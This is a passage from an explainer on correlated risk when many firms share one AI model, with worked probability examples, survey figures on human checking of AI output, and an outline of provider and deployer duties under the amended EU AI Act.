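Even when suppliers reduce faults, they change how faults are distributed. Suppose 1,000 firms each build their own system, and each system has an independent 5% chance of being faulty. Now suppose they all rent the same system instead, which has a 1% chance of a fault that affects every customer.

| | 1,000 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
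| Expected number of faulty deployments | 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| Chance of at least one fault | practically 100% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰, practically zero | 1% |

With separate systems, the number of faulty deployments will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. With the shared system, the expected number is 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

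On average the shared system does less harm, unless harm grows faster than the number of failures. Let *h* be the harm from one firm's fault on its own, and suppose that when all 1,000 firms fail together, each failure does *k* times as much harm. The expected harm is 50*h* with separate systems and 0.01 × 1,000 × *kh* = 10*kh* with a shared one, so the shared system is worse when

10*kh* > 50*h*, that is, when *k* > 5

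For sorting returns, *k* is about 1, because one shop's mistakes do not make another's worse. It could be much higher in lending. If one bank wrongly rejects someone, that person can go to another, but if every bank uses the same faulty model, they can't borrow from any of them.

A shared fault is easier to discover. If each affected customer has a 1% chance of noticing it in any month, the chance that at least one of 1,000 customers notices in the first month is

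1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If 50 firms each had a different fault, at first only about one firm every two months would find its own, and that would not help the other 49. Finding a fault in a supplier's product, however, helps only if the supplier listens and customers hear about it. Epic's customers could read the Michigan results in a medical journal because academics chose to publish them.

In practice the two arrangements overlap. Suppose that all 1,000 firms adapt the same downloaded model, which has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, and each has a further 4% chance of making a mistake of its own. The chance that a given deployment is faulty is then

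1 − 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 5%

The firms can expect about 50 faulty deployments, the same as with separate systems, and they also face the 1% chance of failing together. Renting is safer only to the extent that the supplier's work prevents mistakes that customers would otherwise have made. A hospital that installs a shared sepsis model without testing it takes on the supplier's risk of error while keeping some of its own.

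### Do people check the results?

Human checks can stop a faulty model from doing harm. In DSIT's 2025 survey of British businesses, 84% of those using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced, 67% reported a significant amount, and only 2% reported none. The person in charge of technology answered for each firm, and DSIT notes that the survey doesn't cover AI that staff use without the firm's knowledge, where checks are probably weakest.

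The answers are believable given the work these firms were doing. Of the businesses using AI, 85% used it for language tasks such as generating text, and people usually read a letter before sending it. Adoption has since doubled, so the 2025 figures may not describe the firms that started using AI in 2026.

Formal rules seem less common than informal checks. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme and that 75% experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI sells certification and training, and the 75% figure does not separate trivial failures from serious ones.

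People who review only the cases a model flags will not find the ones it missed. In the Michigan figures, a nurse who investigated every alert could have dismissed all 159 false alarms, but would have missed the 44 patients with sepsis for whom the model raised no alert. Likewise, if the retailer's staff recheck only the garments that the model rejects, they will rescue some good coats but miss the torn ones that it sends back to the shelves. To find those, they have to recheck a random sample of all the garments.

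### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A clothing shop in Dublin that rents a model to sort returns is a deployer, and the company that sells the service is the provider.

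The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Duties under the Act still depend on how risky a use is.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan.

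| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train and test on relevant, representative data | Supply suitable input data, as far as it controls them |
| Instructions | State the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
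| After installation | Monitor performance and correct faults | Watch how the system works and report risks to the provider |

This division broadly matches what each side knows. The provider is responsible for leakage and other faults in the model, and the deployer for using it sensibly. But the Act doesn't clearly require a deployer to repeat the provider's accuracy tests on its own cases, a step that hospitals skipped with the sepsis model.

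These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, they now start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay among eight changes, which also include bans on further practices that took effect on 2 December 2026.

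Providers and deployers already have a duty concerning AI literacy, even for low-risk uses. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks, according to *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have instead had to take measures to support its development. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that the duty remains, but organisations do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular standard.

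Sorting returned clothes is not a high-risk use, so the Dublin shop's main duty under the Act is to help its staff understand the system. An hour showing them how to recheck a random sample would be a sensible way to do this. If the shop rented a tool to rank job applicants, it would have the deployer's duties from December 2027. If it instead adapted an open-weight model to rank them and used it under its own name, it would become the provider and would have to document its data and prove the system's accuracy itself. A firm without specialists could hardly do that, so it has a strong legal reason to buy a tool rather than adapt a model.
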